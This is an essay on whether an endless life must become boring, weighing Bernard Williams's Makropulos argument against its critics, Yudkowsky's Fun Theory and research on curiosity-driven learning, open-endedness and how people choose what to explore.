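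The philosopher Shelly Kagan supposes that after a few billion great paintings, an immortal would have got what there was to get out of them. She would not have seen the next painting before, but it would not be new in a way that could hold her interest. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this treats art as a source of information. They say it would be bizarre for someone who had had many friends to claim she had got what there was to get out of them, because a friend is not valuable mainly for what one learns from her. They also think people often find new things in a book when they reread it after living a little longer.

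These replies work better against the idea that the world has a fixed stock of projects than against premise 2, which is about what one person can care about. Gorman keeps the image of the library but gives each person her own, containing only the books she could bring herself to read. New novels would help an immortal only if they entered her library. Friends are a stronger case, because a woman who makes a new friend at the age of nine thousand does not need the friend to be a new type of person.

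The example of disease also does not fit well with the world that Fun Theory describes. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin argue that there will always be new viruses, so medical researchers will always have something to do. But Yudkowsky asks what would be worth doing once danger and want are gone. In that world nobody could live for the sake of curing people, although there would still be novels to write and friends to visit.

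### Desires that come back

Jeremy Wisnewski (2005) suggested that a categorical desire might run out and later revive. In his example, which Gorman discusses, a musician who wants to be the best ever sets out to master every instrument. He eventually succeeds, but a few centuries later somebody invents a new instrument, and he has something to live for again. He could also invent one himself. Mikel Burley (2009) replied that Wisnewski's imagined cases do not support his claim. One difficulty is that the musician may never have lost his desire to master every instrument, and may only have run out of new ones to learn.

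Even so, the example helps Wisnewski in one respect. Williams allowed that hope alone might keep a person going when his present projects had failed. If the musician expected new instruments, that hope could keep him going until they arrived.

Gorman's own objection is that new instruments would have to differ in an interesting way. A guitar with twice as many strings might be a fresh challenge, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would not, and someone who invented instruments only to have something to learn would soon stop caring about them. Wisnewski therefore shows how an interest could be interrupted without ending, but not that it could last forever.

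Gorman thinks other desires might. One is the desire to paint the best picture one has ever painted, which a painter can satisfy on Monday and have again on Tuesday. It would last only if her paintings could keep improving by amounts she noticed, and whether any life can keep improving like that is a separate problem. The other is the desire to do one good deed a day. The good deeds to be done change with the world and the people in it, so today's may be nothing like yesterday's. If even one person could keep this desire indefinitely, premise 3 would be false.

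### Two kinds of bored people

Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa (2009) questioned whether repetition causes serious boredom. They distinguished situational boredom, a response to a particular dull situation, from habitual boredom, a lasting condition of the person. A boring lecture causes situational boredom, which ends soon after the lecture does. Someone with habitual boredom may be bored anywhere, however many new things she is offered. Situational boredom would not make an immortal life intolerable, and living too long would not cause habitual boredom. They concluded that Williams had not shown that an immortal must be bored.

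This challenges step 4, which moves from running out of interests to permanent boredom. It succeeds against any version of the argument in which repetition is enough to make a person chronically bored. It is less successful against Gorman's version. Williams's immortal is bored because nothing she could enjoy is left, whereas the habitually bored people psychologists can study live in a world that still contains things they might have enjoyed. We can therefore learn little about her from ordinary chronic boredom.

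### Whether it depends on the person

Connie Rosati (2013), whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote at length, thought that whether someone would end up like Elina Makropulos was a matter of luck. Some people find almost everything interesting. Others are content with very little, and even people with narrow interests may keep enjoying them. An endless life would be bad for someone who had few interests and also got bored easily, but Rosati saw nothing in human character as such that made this inevitable. Thompson's *‘Intimations of immortality’* (2018) similarly argues that people have a tendency to get bored but might have lacked it.

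Gorman comes close to agreeing with Williams. Some people might be able to live forever without running out of interests, but nobody has good reason to believe they are one of them, because the only way to find out would be to live far longer than anyone has. People who hope for immortality tend to say that it might bore others but would not bore them, and Gorman thinks they are far too confident.

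On this view, premises 2 and 3 are not true of everyone, and this defeats the claim that an endless life *must* become tedious. Williams could still be right about most people, but to defend the stronger claim he would need to show that human nature rules out every exception, and he gives no argument strong enough to do so.

### When there is always time

Williams feared that immortals would stop caring about anything, which Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call content-boredom. They use motivation-boredom for a different worry, that immortals would still care about things but never get round to them. The philosopher Todd May, for example, once wanted to be a novelist and once hoped to cycle from New York to Arizona. He became a philosopher, and mortals have to live with such choices. If he were immortal, he could do everything in turn, so he would have less to regret but also less reason to start.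 The writer Stephen Cave argues in economic terms that time is valuable because it is scarce, and that people with an infinite amount of it could not decide rationally how to use it.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this depends on whether the immortal can still die. They call a life free of ageing and disease medical immortality, and a life that cannot end true immortality. They think human beings could reasonably hope only for medical immortality, and that a medically immortal person couldn't be sure she would always have time. They cite the longevity researcher Steven Austad's estimate that she would live an average of 5,775 years before a fatal accident.

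That constraint is weak, however, because on Austad's figure her chance of dying in any given year would be less than one in 5,000, so she could put off her novel for a year at very little risk. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that people today live much longer than their ancestors did without becoming listless. But the figures they quote for the richest countries put life expectancy at about 47 in 1900 and 76 at the end of the century. That increase is not much of a guide to the vastly greater one from 76 to 5,775.

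They have a better reply, which applies even to people who can't die. Some opportunities are temporary and some needs are urgent, however long a person lives. The pyramids are crumbling, so anyone who wants to see them has to go before they are gone. A father who wants to see his daughter's first steps has to be there when she takes them, even if both of them will live forever. A man in agony wants relief now, and having plenty of time doesn't comfort him. An immortal might well put off cycling to Arizona forever, but she would still have many reasons to do other things without delay.

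They also imagine a woman who could die but knows that, through endless luck, she never will. She might put everything off, as Cave fears, but she might equally feel so fortunate that she resolves to make something of her life. They do not claim that she would have to feel this way, but their opponents say that listlessness is inevitable, so one believable exception is enough to refute them.

### Becoming somebody else

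In the other half of his dilemma, Williams allows that a person might keep finding new interests but asks whether she would still have reason to look forward to the resulting life. He sets two conditions for having such a reason. The person living in the distant future must be the same person who wants that future now, and her life must offer some hope of satisfying the desires she has now. Fischer calls these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition.

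Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), finds a conflict between the identity condition and Williams's account of Elina Makropulos. Williams seems to think that someone remains the same person over time only if she keeps some of her categorical desires. But if all of Elina's had died, the woman on the stage would no longer be Elina, so Elina could not be bored. To avoid this, Williams could say that she still has her old desires but they no longer move her. He would then have to explain what makes some of her desires truly hers, and Mitchell-Yellin argues that another desire can't make them hers, because she might be just as detached from that one.

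He suggests values instead. To value something is to think it good, respond to it emotionally, see reasons to protect it and be inclined to act on those reasons. He cites research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mostly by whether her moral character had survived, and less by other psychological traits. If he is right, somebody could lose most of her projects over ten thousand years and remain herself in the way that matters. The main danger would then be outliving the things she still valued, like the last speaker of a language, rather than becoming bored. That may describe Elina Makropulos's trouble at least as well as boredom does, since hardly anything is left of the world she grew up in.

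Ordinary lives are a problem for a strict identity condition. Most people of seventy want very different things from what they wanted at seventeen, and nobody concludes that the seventeen-year-old has died. Aaron Smuts (2009) therefore objected that Williams had ignored the possibility of desires changing gradually, with new ones arriving before all the old ones have gone. Gorman thinks this misreads Williams, who did not require anyone's desires to stay the same. In a later essay, Williams wrote that a person might recover an interest in a remote future if he could see the series of changes "leading from here to there".

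### Keeping some projects and changing others

Thompson denies premise 7, that a character must either stay fixed or change beyond recognition. He argues that an immortal could keep some of her most important desires and projects while passing through a great variety of others. For example, a woman could always love her brother and always play the cello, but over the centuries also be a botanist, a judge, a boat-builder and a writer of farces.

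The lasting desires and the passing ones serve different purposes in such a life. Her brother and the cello connect her with the woman she was nine thousand years ago, so that woman had some reason to look forward to the life she has now. Passing interests, such as boats and farces, keep her from getting bored. Williams's dilemma gets much of its force from the assumption that the same desires must do both. Without that assumption, premise 7 looks false. The reply would still fail if she eventually lost her love of the cello, or if she could take an interest in only a finite number of passing projects, because she would then have to return to old ones such as botany.

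She might be happy to return to an old interest if she had forgotten it. Suppose she has enough interests to fill two thousand years and forgets each one within fifteen hundred years of giving it up. She can then cycle through them forever, and each will be fresh when she returns to it. This is another way to deny premise 3, since an interest that has run out could start again from the beginning. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) has an epigraph from T. S. Eliot about exploring until we arrive where we started "and know the place for the first time".

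Gorman raises two doubts. Memory does not simply discard whatever is oldest, and the facts that made a pursuit boring may be the ones a person remembers. Also, an intelligent immortal who had forgotten her past would work out that she had probably been a botanist before, perhaps many times. Some people would find this too futile to bear and others wouldn't mind, so Gorman thinks the outcome would again depend on the person.

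Forgetting also relieves the feeling of boredom more than it addresses boredom as a value. A woman who studies botany for the fortieth time, with no memory of the earlier times, feels all the excitement of the first. But if it matters that a life should not repeat itself, it still matters when she can't remember the repetition. She is in much the same position as a mind that replays its best experience for ever, except that her cycle lasts two thousand years. Forgetting makes the other side of the dilemma worse too, because the more she forgets, the less she has in common with the person who first hoped to live so long. She would largely avoid this problem if she forgot the details of botany and remembered her brother, but she might not be able to choose what she forgot.

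### One more day

Yudkowsky has a short answer to how anyone could want to live forever. The young hero of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010, says that he wants to live one more day and that tomorrow he will want the same. He concludes, by mathematical induction, that he wants to live forever. Induction proves a claim for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and that, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

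As a proof, this assumes what Williams denies. He thinks that a person who wants to go on living will one day stop wanting to. A guest enjoying a party wants to stay for another five minutes, and keeps wanting this for hours, but eventually she wants to go home.

The answer is more useful as an account of what wanting an endless life involves. A person can want a life with no fixed end if she expects that each day she will have some reason to want the next one. She doesn't need a plan for eternity, or a single project large enough to fill it. Her reasons can differ from day to day, which allows the kind of gradual change that Smuts and Thompson describe.

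It runs into trouble when the changes add up. Suppose Anna has a thousand desires, and in each century she loses a tenth of those she has left and gains new ones in their place. She keeps nine-tenths of what she cares about each time, so she always has plenty of reason to want the next century. After ten centuries she has about 350 of her original desires, after fifty she has about five, and after a hundred she has almost certainly none. In each century Anna wants the life she will have in the next, but it doesn't follow that in the first century she wants the life she will have in the hundredth. If fifty of her desires were permanent, as Thompson's reply would have it, she would always share at least those with her earliest self.

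It is not clear how bad this is for Anna. Premise 6 is only that she has no reason now to want that distant life. That does not give her a reason to prevent it, and people are not usually troubled to learn that the world will contain strangers. She would not do better to die on any particular day, since she has a great deal to live for every day. So this half of the dilemma supports indifference to the remote parts of an endless life much better than it supports the view that death would be good.

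People can also want another day without having any good reason to. *Longevity*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, observes that the raw will to live can survive the loss of most or all of a person's reasons for living, as when a mortally injured bird struggles to reach safety until it dies. Peer, too, wants to live another day so that he can carve another table leg, though his earlier self might have rejected that life if he had been told about it. A daily wish to go on shows that a life is still bearable to the person living it, but not that it is worth living or that an earlier self would have recognised it as what he had hoped for. Yudkowsky needs his other conditions to establish those things, particularly the condition that people should change by steps they can understand.

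### The difference between endless and long

Many arguments about immortality are really about living for a very long time. In their debate book *Should You Choose to Live Forever* (2024), Cave and Fischer disagree about whether to want immortality. Cave thinks that anyone who wants it faces a series of dilemmas, including one between boredom and meaninglessness. Fischer defends the prospect of "radically longer lives" that would still be recognisably human but need not be endless. His first paper on the subject was "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), and a later one was "Why Immortality Could Be Good" (2024).

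Suppose that in every century a person has a 1 per cent chance of falling into permanent boredom. Her chance of avoiding it for *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ. For a hundred centuries that is 37 per cent, and many people would accept those odds for ten thousand years of life. But the chance keeps falling towards zero, so in an endless life she is certain to become permanently bored, and her boredom will last infinitely longer than her enjoyment did.

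Now suppose the chance shrinks as she gets older, and is 1/(*n* + 1)² in century *n*. It is a quarter in the first century, a ninth in the second and a sixteenth in the third. Her chance of escaping boredom for the first two centuries is 3/4 × 8/9, or two-thirds. When we multiply more of these fractions, most of the factors cancel, and the chance of reaching the end of century *N* unbored is (*N* + 2)/(2*N* + 2). This approaches a half as *N* grows but never falls below it.

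| Centuries lived | Unbored if the chance is always 1% | Unbored if the chance is 1/(*n* + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.05% |
| No end | 0 | 50% |

The person whose chance shrinks is much worse off for the first few thousand years and far better off after that. But the risk has to shrink fast enough. If it were 1/(*n* + 1) in century *n*, only about 1 per cent of people would be unbored after a hundred centuries, and in the limit none would be. Some people escape boredom forever only if the chances for all the centuries add up to a finite total. So even a small risk of permanent boredom is enough for Williams's conclusion if it never shrinks, while a large one may not be if it shrinks fast enough.

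Nobody knows how the risk of permanent boredom would change over time, but there is one reason to expect it to fall across a population. If Rosati and Gorman are right, some people are more prone to it than others. Suppose half the population can never become permanently bored, and the other half have a 2 per cent chance in each century. After a hundred centuries, about 88 per cent of those still interested in life would belong to the immune half. The average risk among those still interested would have dropped from 1 per cent to about a quarter of 1 per cent, though no individual's risk had changed. A person who had lived happily for ten thousand years would have much better evidence about her temperament than anyone has today.

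The figures also hold only if nobody recovers. If a bored person had a 10 per cent chance of recovering in each century, and an interested person had a 1 per cent chance of becoming bored, the chance of recovery would change the result. Over an endless life, a person would be bored for an average of one century in eleven. That would be unpleasant, but few people would call it a reason not to live. Desires that come back, such as those Wisnewski described, would therefore matter a great deal even if each sometimes failed.

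Permanent boredom is even less likely in a life that can end. If Austad's medically immortal people had a constant 1 per cent chance of permanent boredom in each century, accidents would kill a little under two thirds of them before they became bored.

Gorman ends by asking whether anyone should drink an elixir of immortality. Someone who drank it would gain something of infinite value if she turned out to be the sort of person who never ran out of interests, but would otherwise suffer an infinite loss. Refusing it would leave her with an ordinary life of finite value. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has no agreed way to weigh an infinite gain against an infinite loss, so Gorman advises great caution.

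But the loss is infinite only if she can't stop. Someone who could choose when to die would risk a period of boredom, perhaps a long one, while she made sure it wouldn't lift. She could weigh that risk against all the centuries before it and the chance that the boredom would never come. Gorman's caution is sound for an elixir that makes death impossible, but the one in Čapek's play wore off after three hundred years, and Elina Makropulos was free to refuse another dose.

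## Novelty that teaches and novelty that does not

Most of the replies to Williams depend on new things turning up, such as instruments, friends and novels. Gorman's trumpet with a slightly longer bell shows why newness alone is not enough, since nobody would go on living to play it. Things that are new in this weak sense are easy to make. A pack of cards can lie in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so a woman who shuffled one properly every minute for a trillion years would almost certainly never repeat an order, but she would soon be bored.

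A level of *Super Mario Brothers* with its pixels recoloured is dull because it is almost the same as the level she already knows, whereas each shuffled pack is completely different from the last but teaches her nothing about the next. Both fail Yudkowsky's test that a new thing must still have something to teach.

### What the first cube teaches

Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. An intelligent person who had never seen anything like it would have a lot to discover. She would find that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave almost everything else in place, and that she can reuse these sequences as tools. She might also discover parity, which is why no series of turns can swap only two pieces. As a child, Yudkowsky struggled with a cube for months, then got a book of solutions from the library and worked out that somebody had taken his cube apart and put it back together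 in an unsolvable position.

A second scrambled cube may still be difficult and enjoyable, but it won't seem as strange to the beginner, who now has the tools she learned on the first. Yudkowsky doubts that a bigger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, would teach her anything as basic as parity. In *Complex Novelty*, he writes, "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun." A deep insight makes many other problems easier, and so less novel. It also brings harder problems within reach, and whether these make up for the loss depends on the size of Fun Space.

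How much a person learns from something new does not depend on how different it looks. New colours in a video game usually give the player no new problem to solve, but pictures on a Rubik's Cube do. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who had solved the cube at school, was pleased to get one with pictures on its faces decades later. The old method came back quickly, but it sometimes left a centre square upside down. This problem was new because nobody can see which way up a centre is on a plain cube.

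Another reader defended Peer's table legs on similar grounds. A carver might think his theory of table legs was complete, then find something crawling inside the 89,402nd. That leg would be novel because he would have to revise his theory. But the reader put the chance of learning anything useful at perhaps one in 162,329, and at those odds a carver who wanted surprises would do better to look for insects directly.

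### Counting the bits saved

In December 2008, the month when Yudkowsky's series began, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a formal version of much the same idea. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an agent that stores all its experience and keeps looking for a shorter way to describe it. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula, but it greatly shortens the description of any number of falling apples, because the agent only has to record whatever the law fails to predict. Experience is interesting while its description is getting shorter:

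interest = length under the old model − length under the improved model

Lengths are measured in bits, the ones and zeros a computer would need to store the description. They include the length of the model itself. Both models must describe the same experience, because otherwise an eventful day would lengthen the description and look like a failure to learn. Compression progress is the number of bits saved.

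Suppose an agent receives three streams of 1,000 bits each. The first repeats "01" five hundred times. The second records coin tosses. The third might encode an unfamiliar piece of music, in which the agent notices first the beat, then a recurring tune, then how the tune varies.

| Stream | Length at first | After one improvement | After two | After three | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 980, 0, 0 |
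| Noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rich stream | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 450 | 300, 200, 50 |

The agent learns the simple pattern at once and has nothing more to learn from it. It never gains anything from the noise, because a memorised record of the coin tosses would be as long as the tosses themselves. Only the music holds its interest for a while. Schmidhuber similarly recommends next playing a song with a pattern you are about to recognise, rather than one you have just heard ten times in a row or one too strange to follow.

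The simple pattern saves more bits in total than the music, 980 against 550. But an agent that wanted only to save bits would soon stop gaining from trivial patterns, because after a few of them it would learn the general idea of a short pattern repeated many times. When it met "001" over and over, its existing model would already describe the stream in about 20 bits, and it would gain nothing. The same is true of the second Rubik's Cube. An agent that could not generalise would go on gaining 980 bits from each new pattern, which is the point of Yudkowsky's joke that Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg an exciting challenge.

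The formula also applies to the immortal who forgets botany and takes it up again. If she keeps her old notes but forgets the ideas that made sense of them, her shortest description of the notes gets longer, so her compression progress is negative. When she relearns the ideas, she only recovers what she lost, so her total progress over the cycle is zero.

How interesting something is depends on who is looking at it. In *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021), Liapis, Martínez and colleagues illustrate Schmidhuber's theory with readers, who enjoy simple texts as beginners but later find them predictable. Some learners also can't detect certain patterns. The digits of π look random to anyone who only counts how often each digit follows another, though a short program can produce them all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer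 with limited computing power can extract from data, which may be a lot for one observer and none for another. So when someone finds nothing left to learn in a subject, it may still contain patterns that she is unable to see.

### Agents that watch television

Schmidhuber came to this measure by correcting a mistake. Researchers often train programs by rewarding them for success, but a program in a maze may wander for a long time before it finds the exit and earns its first reward. One remedy is to give it a second, internal reward for curiosity. In 1990 Schmidhuber made this reward proportional to the program's errors in predicting what it would see next, assuming that its predictions would improve wherever they were bad. By 1991 he had seen that this could fail where the errors came from chance, and he began to reward improvement in the predictions instead.

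This failure is now known as the noisy-television problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, credit the name to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. An agent exploring a maze comes across a television showing static. The agent can't predict the next picture, so it keeps earning a reward for being wrong for as long as it stays. In another version, the agent holds the remote control and can switch the television on.

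Suppose the agent's error is always 10 in front of the television, but falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 as it explores a corridor. If the agent is rewarded for the size of its error, the television is always the better choice. If it is rewarded for reducing its error, it gets nothing from the television and 4, then 2, then 1 from the corridor, so it explores the corridor and then looks for another.

Other methods eventually let agents stop watching the television, but the agents waste a lot of experience on it first. Hou and colleagues use one network to predict what the agent will see, and another to estimate how wrong the first would have been before its latest update. The agent's reward is the improvement, on a logarithmic scale. They added artificial noise to a three-dimensional maze and to Atari games, and their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than the agents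 they compared it with.

Rewarding progress also has a drawback, because some worthwhile problems yield no progress for a long time. Schmidhuber made hundreds of frustrating attempts at a drawing before he found the simple geometry it needed. An agent that judged the task by its last ten attempts would have given up. His theory allows for persistence, since the agent is supposed to seek the progress it expects and not just repeat what has recently brought progress, but the agent then needs some reason to expect progress. People may form such expectations. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes research by Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo, who found that curiosity depends partly on whether a person thinks exploring further will teach her something.

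### Worlds that keep teaching

Any one piece of music will stop being interesting, so a long life needs a supply of new things to learn from. Computer scientists study a similar requirement called open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items.

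- The system is novel if, for any fixed *t* and any later item *T*, there is a still later item that the observer would predict worse.
- It is learnable if, for any given item *T*, the error falls as *t* increases.

A television showing static fails the first condition, because once the observer knows the odds of each pattern, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a series of aircraft designs. A mouse can't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of engineering finds nothing new in them, but a student of engineering finds them new and can learn from them.

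The definition sets no minimum on how much each item must teach. Suppose an observer who has seen *t* items predicts item *T* with an error of 1 + 1/*t* − 1/*T*. The error rises with *T* and falls with *t*, so the system is open-ended. But the eleventh item reduces the observer's error about any later one by only 1/110, and the thousand-and-first reduces it by about a millionth. A life like that would remain open-ended forever while becoming duller every year.

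A learner may also run out of memory before she runs out of things to learn. Hughes and colleagues describe someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a helpful order, so that each makes later ones easier to follow. Once her memory is full, she forgets old articles as she reads new ones. If she forgets what a derivative is, she can no longer understand the chain rule, though the encyclopaedia has not changed. They think human technology stays open-ended for people only because we compress our knowledge into a form we can collectively remember.

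Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep learning new things without getting better at anything. They ask how much information about the world an agent needs to earn a given average reward. They define a world as open-ended if the amount of information some agent puts to use can keep growing at a steady rate. The two levers discussed earlier fail this test because one bit is enough to specify which to pull, and even a choice among a thousand levers takes only about ten. If every pull revealed a number with infinitely many decimal places, the agent would receive unlimited information, but nearly all of it would be useless.

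Their example of an open-ended world amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch changes the reward by an unknown amount, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Turning on an untested switch therefore lowers the reward on average, but about 16 per cent of switches raise it. An agent that keeps testing switches can leave the good ones on and increase its reward without limit, gaining about 0.08 on average for each switch whose effect it has learned.

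This world would be miserable to live in. Each switch is independent of the others, so the agent would learn nothing about one from another and would never have an insight as general as parity. Its work would be much like carving table legs, except that it would get a reward. Zhu and Van Roy were defining useful learning for machines rather than a good life, and in other ways their requirement is too strict for Fun Theory. A woman who read history for its own sake might never do anything better as a result, but she would hardly be wasting her time. The requirement fits games and crafts better. A game designer who commented on *Complex Novelty* thought fun came from learning new skills, and a skill is knowledge a person can use.

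With the switches, one lesson cannot build on another. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports on simulated communities of language-model agents, AI programs that leave pieces of writing for one another. Agents produced new work at a higher rate in two versions of the simulation, one with abundant resources and one that charged them for writing, but the work was less complex, scoring 0.63 and 0.60 against 0.68 in the standard version. These scores alone are weak evidence, because random text can do well on some of the measures behind them, such as how hard a text is to compress. The record of which texts drew on earlier ones is better evidence, and it shows that later work did not build on much of the extra novelty.

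### Whether people look for progress

Schmidhuber suggested testing his theory on people by checking whether they find a task most rewarding when they are improving fastest. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) ran a related experiment in which 382 people played an online game about what four families of monsters like to eat. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined whether they liked fries or salad. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on two features together. The fourth was a kind of noisy television, because the game chose the food at random.

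After fifteen compulsory rounds with each family, the players chose which families to play for another 250 rounds. The researchers told 186 of them to play whatever they wished. These players spent a third of their rounds on the easiest family and 23 per cent on the random one, but 52 of them mastered all three learnable families without being asked. The researchers told the other 196 to learn as much as possible for a test. In this group, 88 mastered all three, but the players spent 37 per cent of their rounds on the random family, more than on any other. Much like Schmidhuber's agents of 1990, the players who were trying to learn favoured the family on which they made the most mistakes. This may have been reasonable at first, since nobody had told them that the family was random.

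Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each player's choices from how often the player had recently been right about each family and how much that rate had recently changed. For more than 70 per cent of players, the two measures together predicted choices better than either alone. Among players who mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought difficulty.

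This is good evidence that progress affects what people choose, but not that most people seek it. The average weight players gave progress was only 0.08 in the group without a test and 0.06 in the group with one, with standard deviations above 0.6. Many players must have had negative weights, so they tended to leave a family when they were improving at it. The game also paid a dollar and took no more than an hour, so we can learn little from it about what would hold someone's interest for a century.

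*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and Mars, is more favourable to Schmidhuber. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning faster there. When they moved on, both how much they expected to learn and how new the next environment looked influenced their choice.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that the theory has no standard formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose measuring the size of a change in performance, regardless of its direction. That makes sense in a changing world, where a sudden drop in performance often means there is something new to learn. But it would be a strange measure of a good life, because the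 immortal botanist would get credit for forgetting her botany as well as for relearning it.

### People who like doing the same thing again

Repetition can hide a good deal of learning, which partly answers the readers who thought Yudkowsky was describing only his own taste. Schmidhuber taught himself to juggle as an adult. An observer would have seen him throw the same three balls again and again, but he was learning to keep them in the air for one second, then two, then four. In the mirror, he saw himself grinning like an idiot whenever he improved.

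Learning can't be the only source of fun, because people also enjoy repeating things that no longer teach them anything. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) distinguish two kinds of fun. Novelty fun comes from new information, as when a biologist using her usual methods finds an unknown beetle in the rainforest. Process fun comes from the activity itself, even when the material is familiar, as when someone hears a favourite song again in a different mood. Another of their examples is Leonhard Euler proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, about two thousand years after Euclid had proved it. Some activities, such as washing the dishes, normally provide neither kind of fun.

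Euler's proof taught something new about an old fact, so it easily passes Yudkowsky's test. The song may pass too if the listener notices something new, but often she just likes the song. Ziesche and Yampolskiy count both as process fun, because they include anything whose process is fun for the mind doing it. They accept that a suitably altered mind could enjoy washing dishes without end, so Peer's table legs would count as well. Their category accurately describes what people enjoy, but we can't use it to judge whether repeated pleasures are enough for a good life.

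Schmidhuber avoids the difficulty by limiting his claim. He says that the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day is not the kind of reward his theory is about. Yudkowsky would do well to limit his claim in the same way. A bath, a song or a visit to a friend probably does not have to contain a lesson to be worth having, though a very long life made up entirely of such things would plausibly lack something important.

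The objection is strongest when it concerns people who would be content with such a life. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate have studied what they call a psychologically rich life, one full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. This is close to a life of learnable novelty. In a 2020 study by Oishi and colleagues, people in nine countries chose whether their ideal life would be happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. Only about 7 to 17 per cent, depending on the country, chose the psychologically rich life.

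Most people do not put novelty first when they have to pick one kind of life, but those who would give up variety for happiness may still want it, just as someone who would give up music for food may still love music. The same researchers asked Americans and Koreans about their greatest regrets, and roughly 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said that undoing that regret would have made their lives richer, as opposed to happier or more meaningful. The participants were also presumably thinking of lives of ordinary length. A man who bowls every Thursday for fifty years bowls on about 2,600 evenings, and his contentment is weak evidence about how he would feel after five million.

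If the bowler were still content then, Yudkowsky could tell him that his life lacks something valuable, but it is not clear why the bowler should care, since he does not want it and would not miss it. The better conclusion is that a good world must offer learnable novelty, not that everyone must take it. A world with only bowling would be bad for people who want to keep learning, and those who want only to bowl could still do so in a world full of new things to learn.

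Even then the two groups might have to compete for resources. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that ever more complex entertainment would probably use far more energy than endless games of *Mario Kart*. The reader suggested splitting the energy equally, so that those with simple tastes could make their half last much longer.

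## Whether there is always something new to learn

Yudkowsky doubts that a world full of new things to learn would eventually run out of them. His argument in *Complex Novelty* begins with the kind of problem a mind can enjoy. An adult learns nothing from another game of tic-tac-toe, or from a problem so far beyond her that she can't tell why she failed. The problems she can enjoy lie in between. As she learns, some of these become too easy, while some problems that used to be impossible become merely very hard.

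A more intelligent mind gets through its problems faster, but it can also take on problems that a simpler mind cannot. A chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would soon bore a person, but Yudkowsky would bet that nobody could train one to solve a Rubik's Cube, let alone to understand parity. He thinks that human Fun Space is larger than a chimpanzee's by much more than the difference in brain size. A brain that can hold *N* bits can represent roughly 2ᴺ different problems, so each extra bit doubles the number. Most of these problems are trivial, impossible or repeats of the same lesson. Yet even if the enjoyable ones increased only as *N*², Yudkowsky thinks there would still be "way more fun than you can handle".

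That conclusion depends on how much there is to learn, as well as how fast that amount grows with brain size. Suppose a chimpanzee had enough to keep it interested for a hundred years. A human being, with a brain four times as large, would have sixteen times as much under the *N*² rule. That would last 1,600 years, or less if she also learned faster.

Yudkowsky's other way of estimating how much there is to learn is more persuasive. He imagines collecting everything people have ever learned from science, stories, games, plots and love affairs, and keeping only one copy of each lesson. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived so far. If only one life in a thousand held a lesson found in no other, and each lesson took a week to learn, the collection would take one person nearly two million years to learn, and it would leave out everything nobody has tried yet.

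This is a good reason to think that a mind like ours could find new things to learn for a very long time. It doesn't show that such a mind could do so for ever, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it could. He expects people to become more intelligent and to leave each level of intelligence with nearly all of its possibilities unexplored, which he finds a little sad. An endless supply of new things to learn would therefore depend on minds growing endlessly, which would take resources.

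He also assumes that larger minds can understand things that smaller ones can't. He thinks Greg Egan believes the opposite, that human beings can understand anything understandable. One commenter took Egan's side, arguing that a mind able to design a general-purpose computer could in principle understand any class of problem. New classes might then run out within a couple of million years, or even a couple of thousand. The commenter later reconsidered and suggested that new parts added to a brain might open up new classes of problem, much as the visual cortex lets people enjoy pictures. The second view seems more likely, since a patient person with enough paper could check a proof a billion lines long and might still have no idea why the theorem was true.

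### What fits in a finite memory

We can calculate a limit on novelty for a mind that never grows. Suppose its memory holds *N* bits, nothing reaches it from outside, and its present state always determines the next. It has only 2ᴺ possible states, so within 2ᴺ steps it must return to an earlier one, and it will then repeat the same cycle for ever.

The limit is very high. Three hundred bits, enough to store about forty letters of ordinary text, allow 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A mind that took a trillion steps a second would need about 6 × 10⁷⁰ years to pass through them all. It might start repeating itself much earlier, though. If each state led to another chosen at random, the first repetition would typically come after about 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps, or 6 × 10²⁵ years. Not every new state would teach the mind something, either, because most would differ the way one shuffled pack of cards differs from another.

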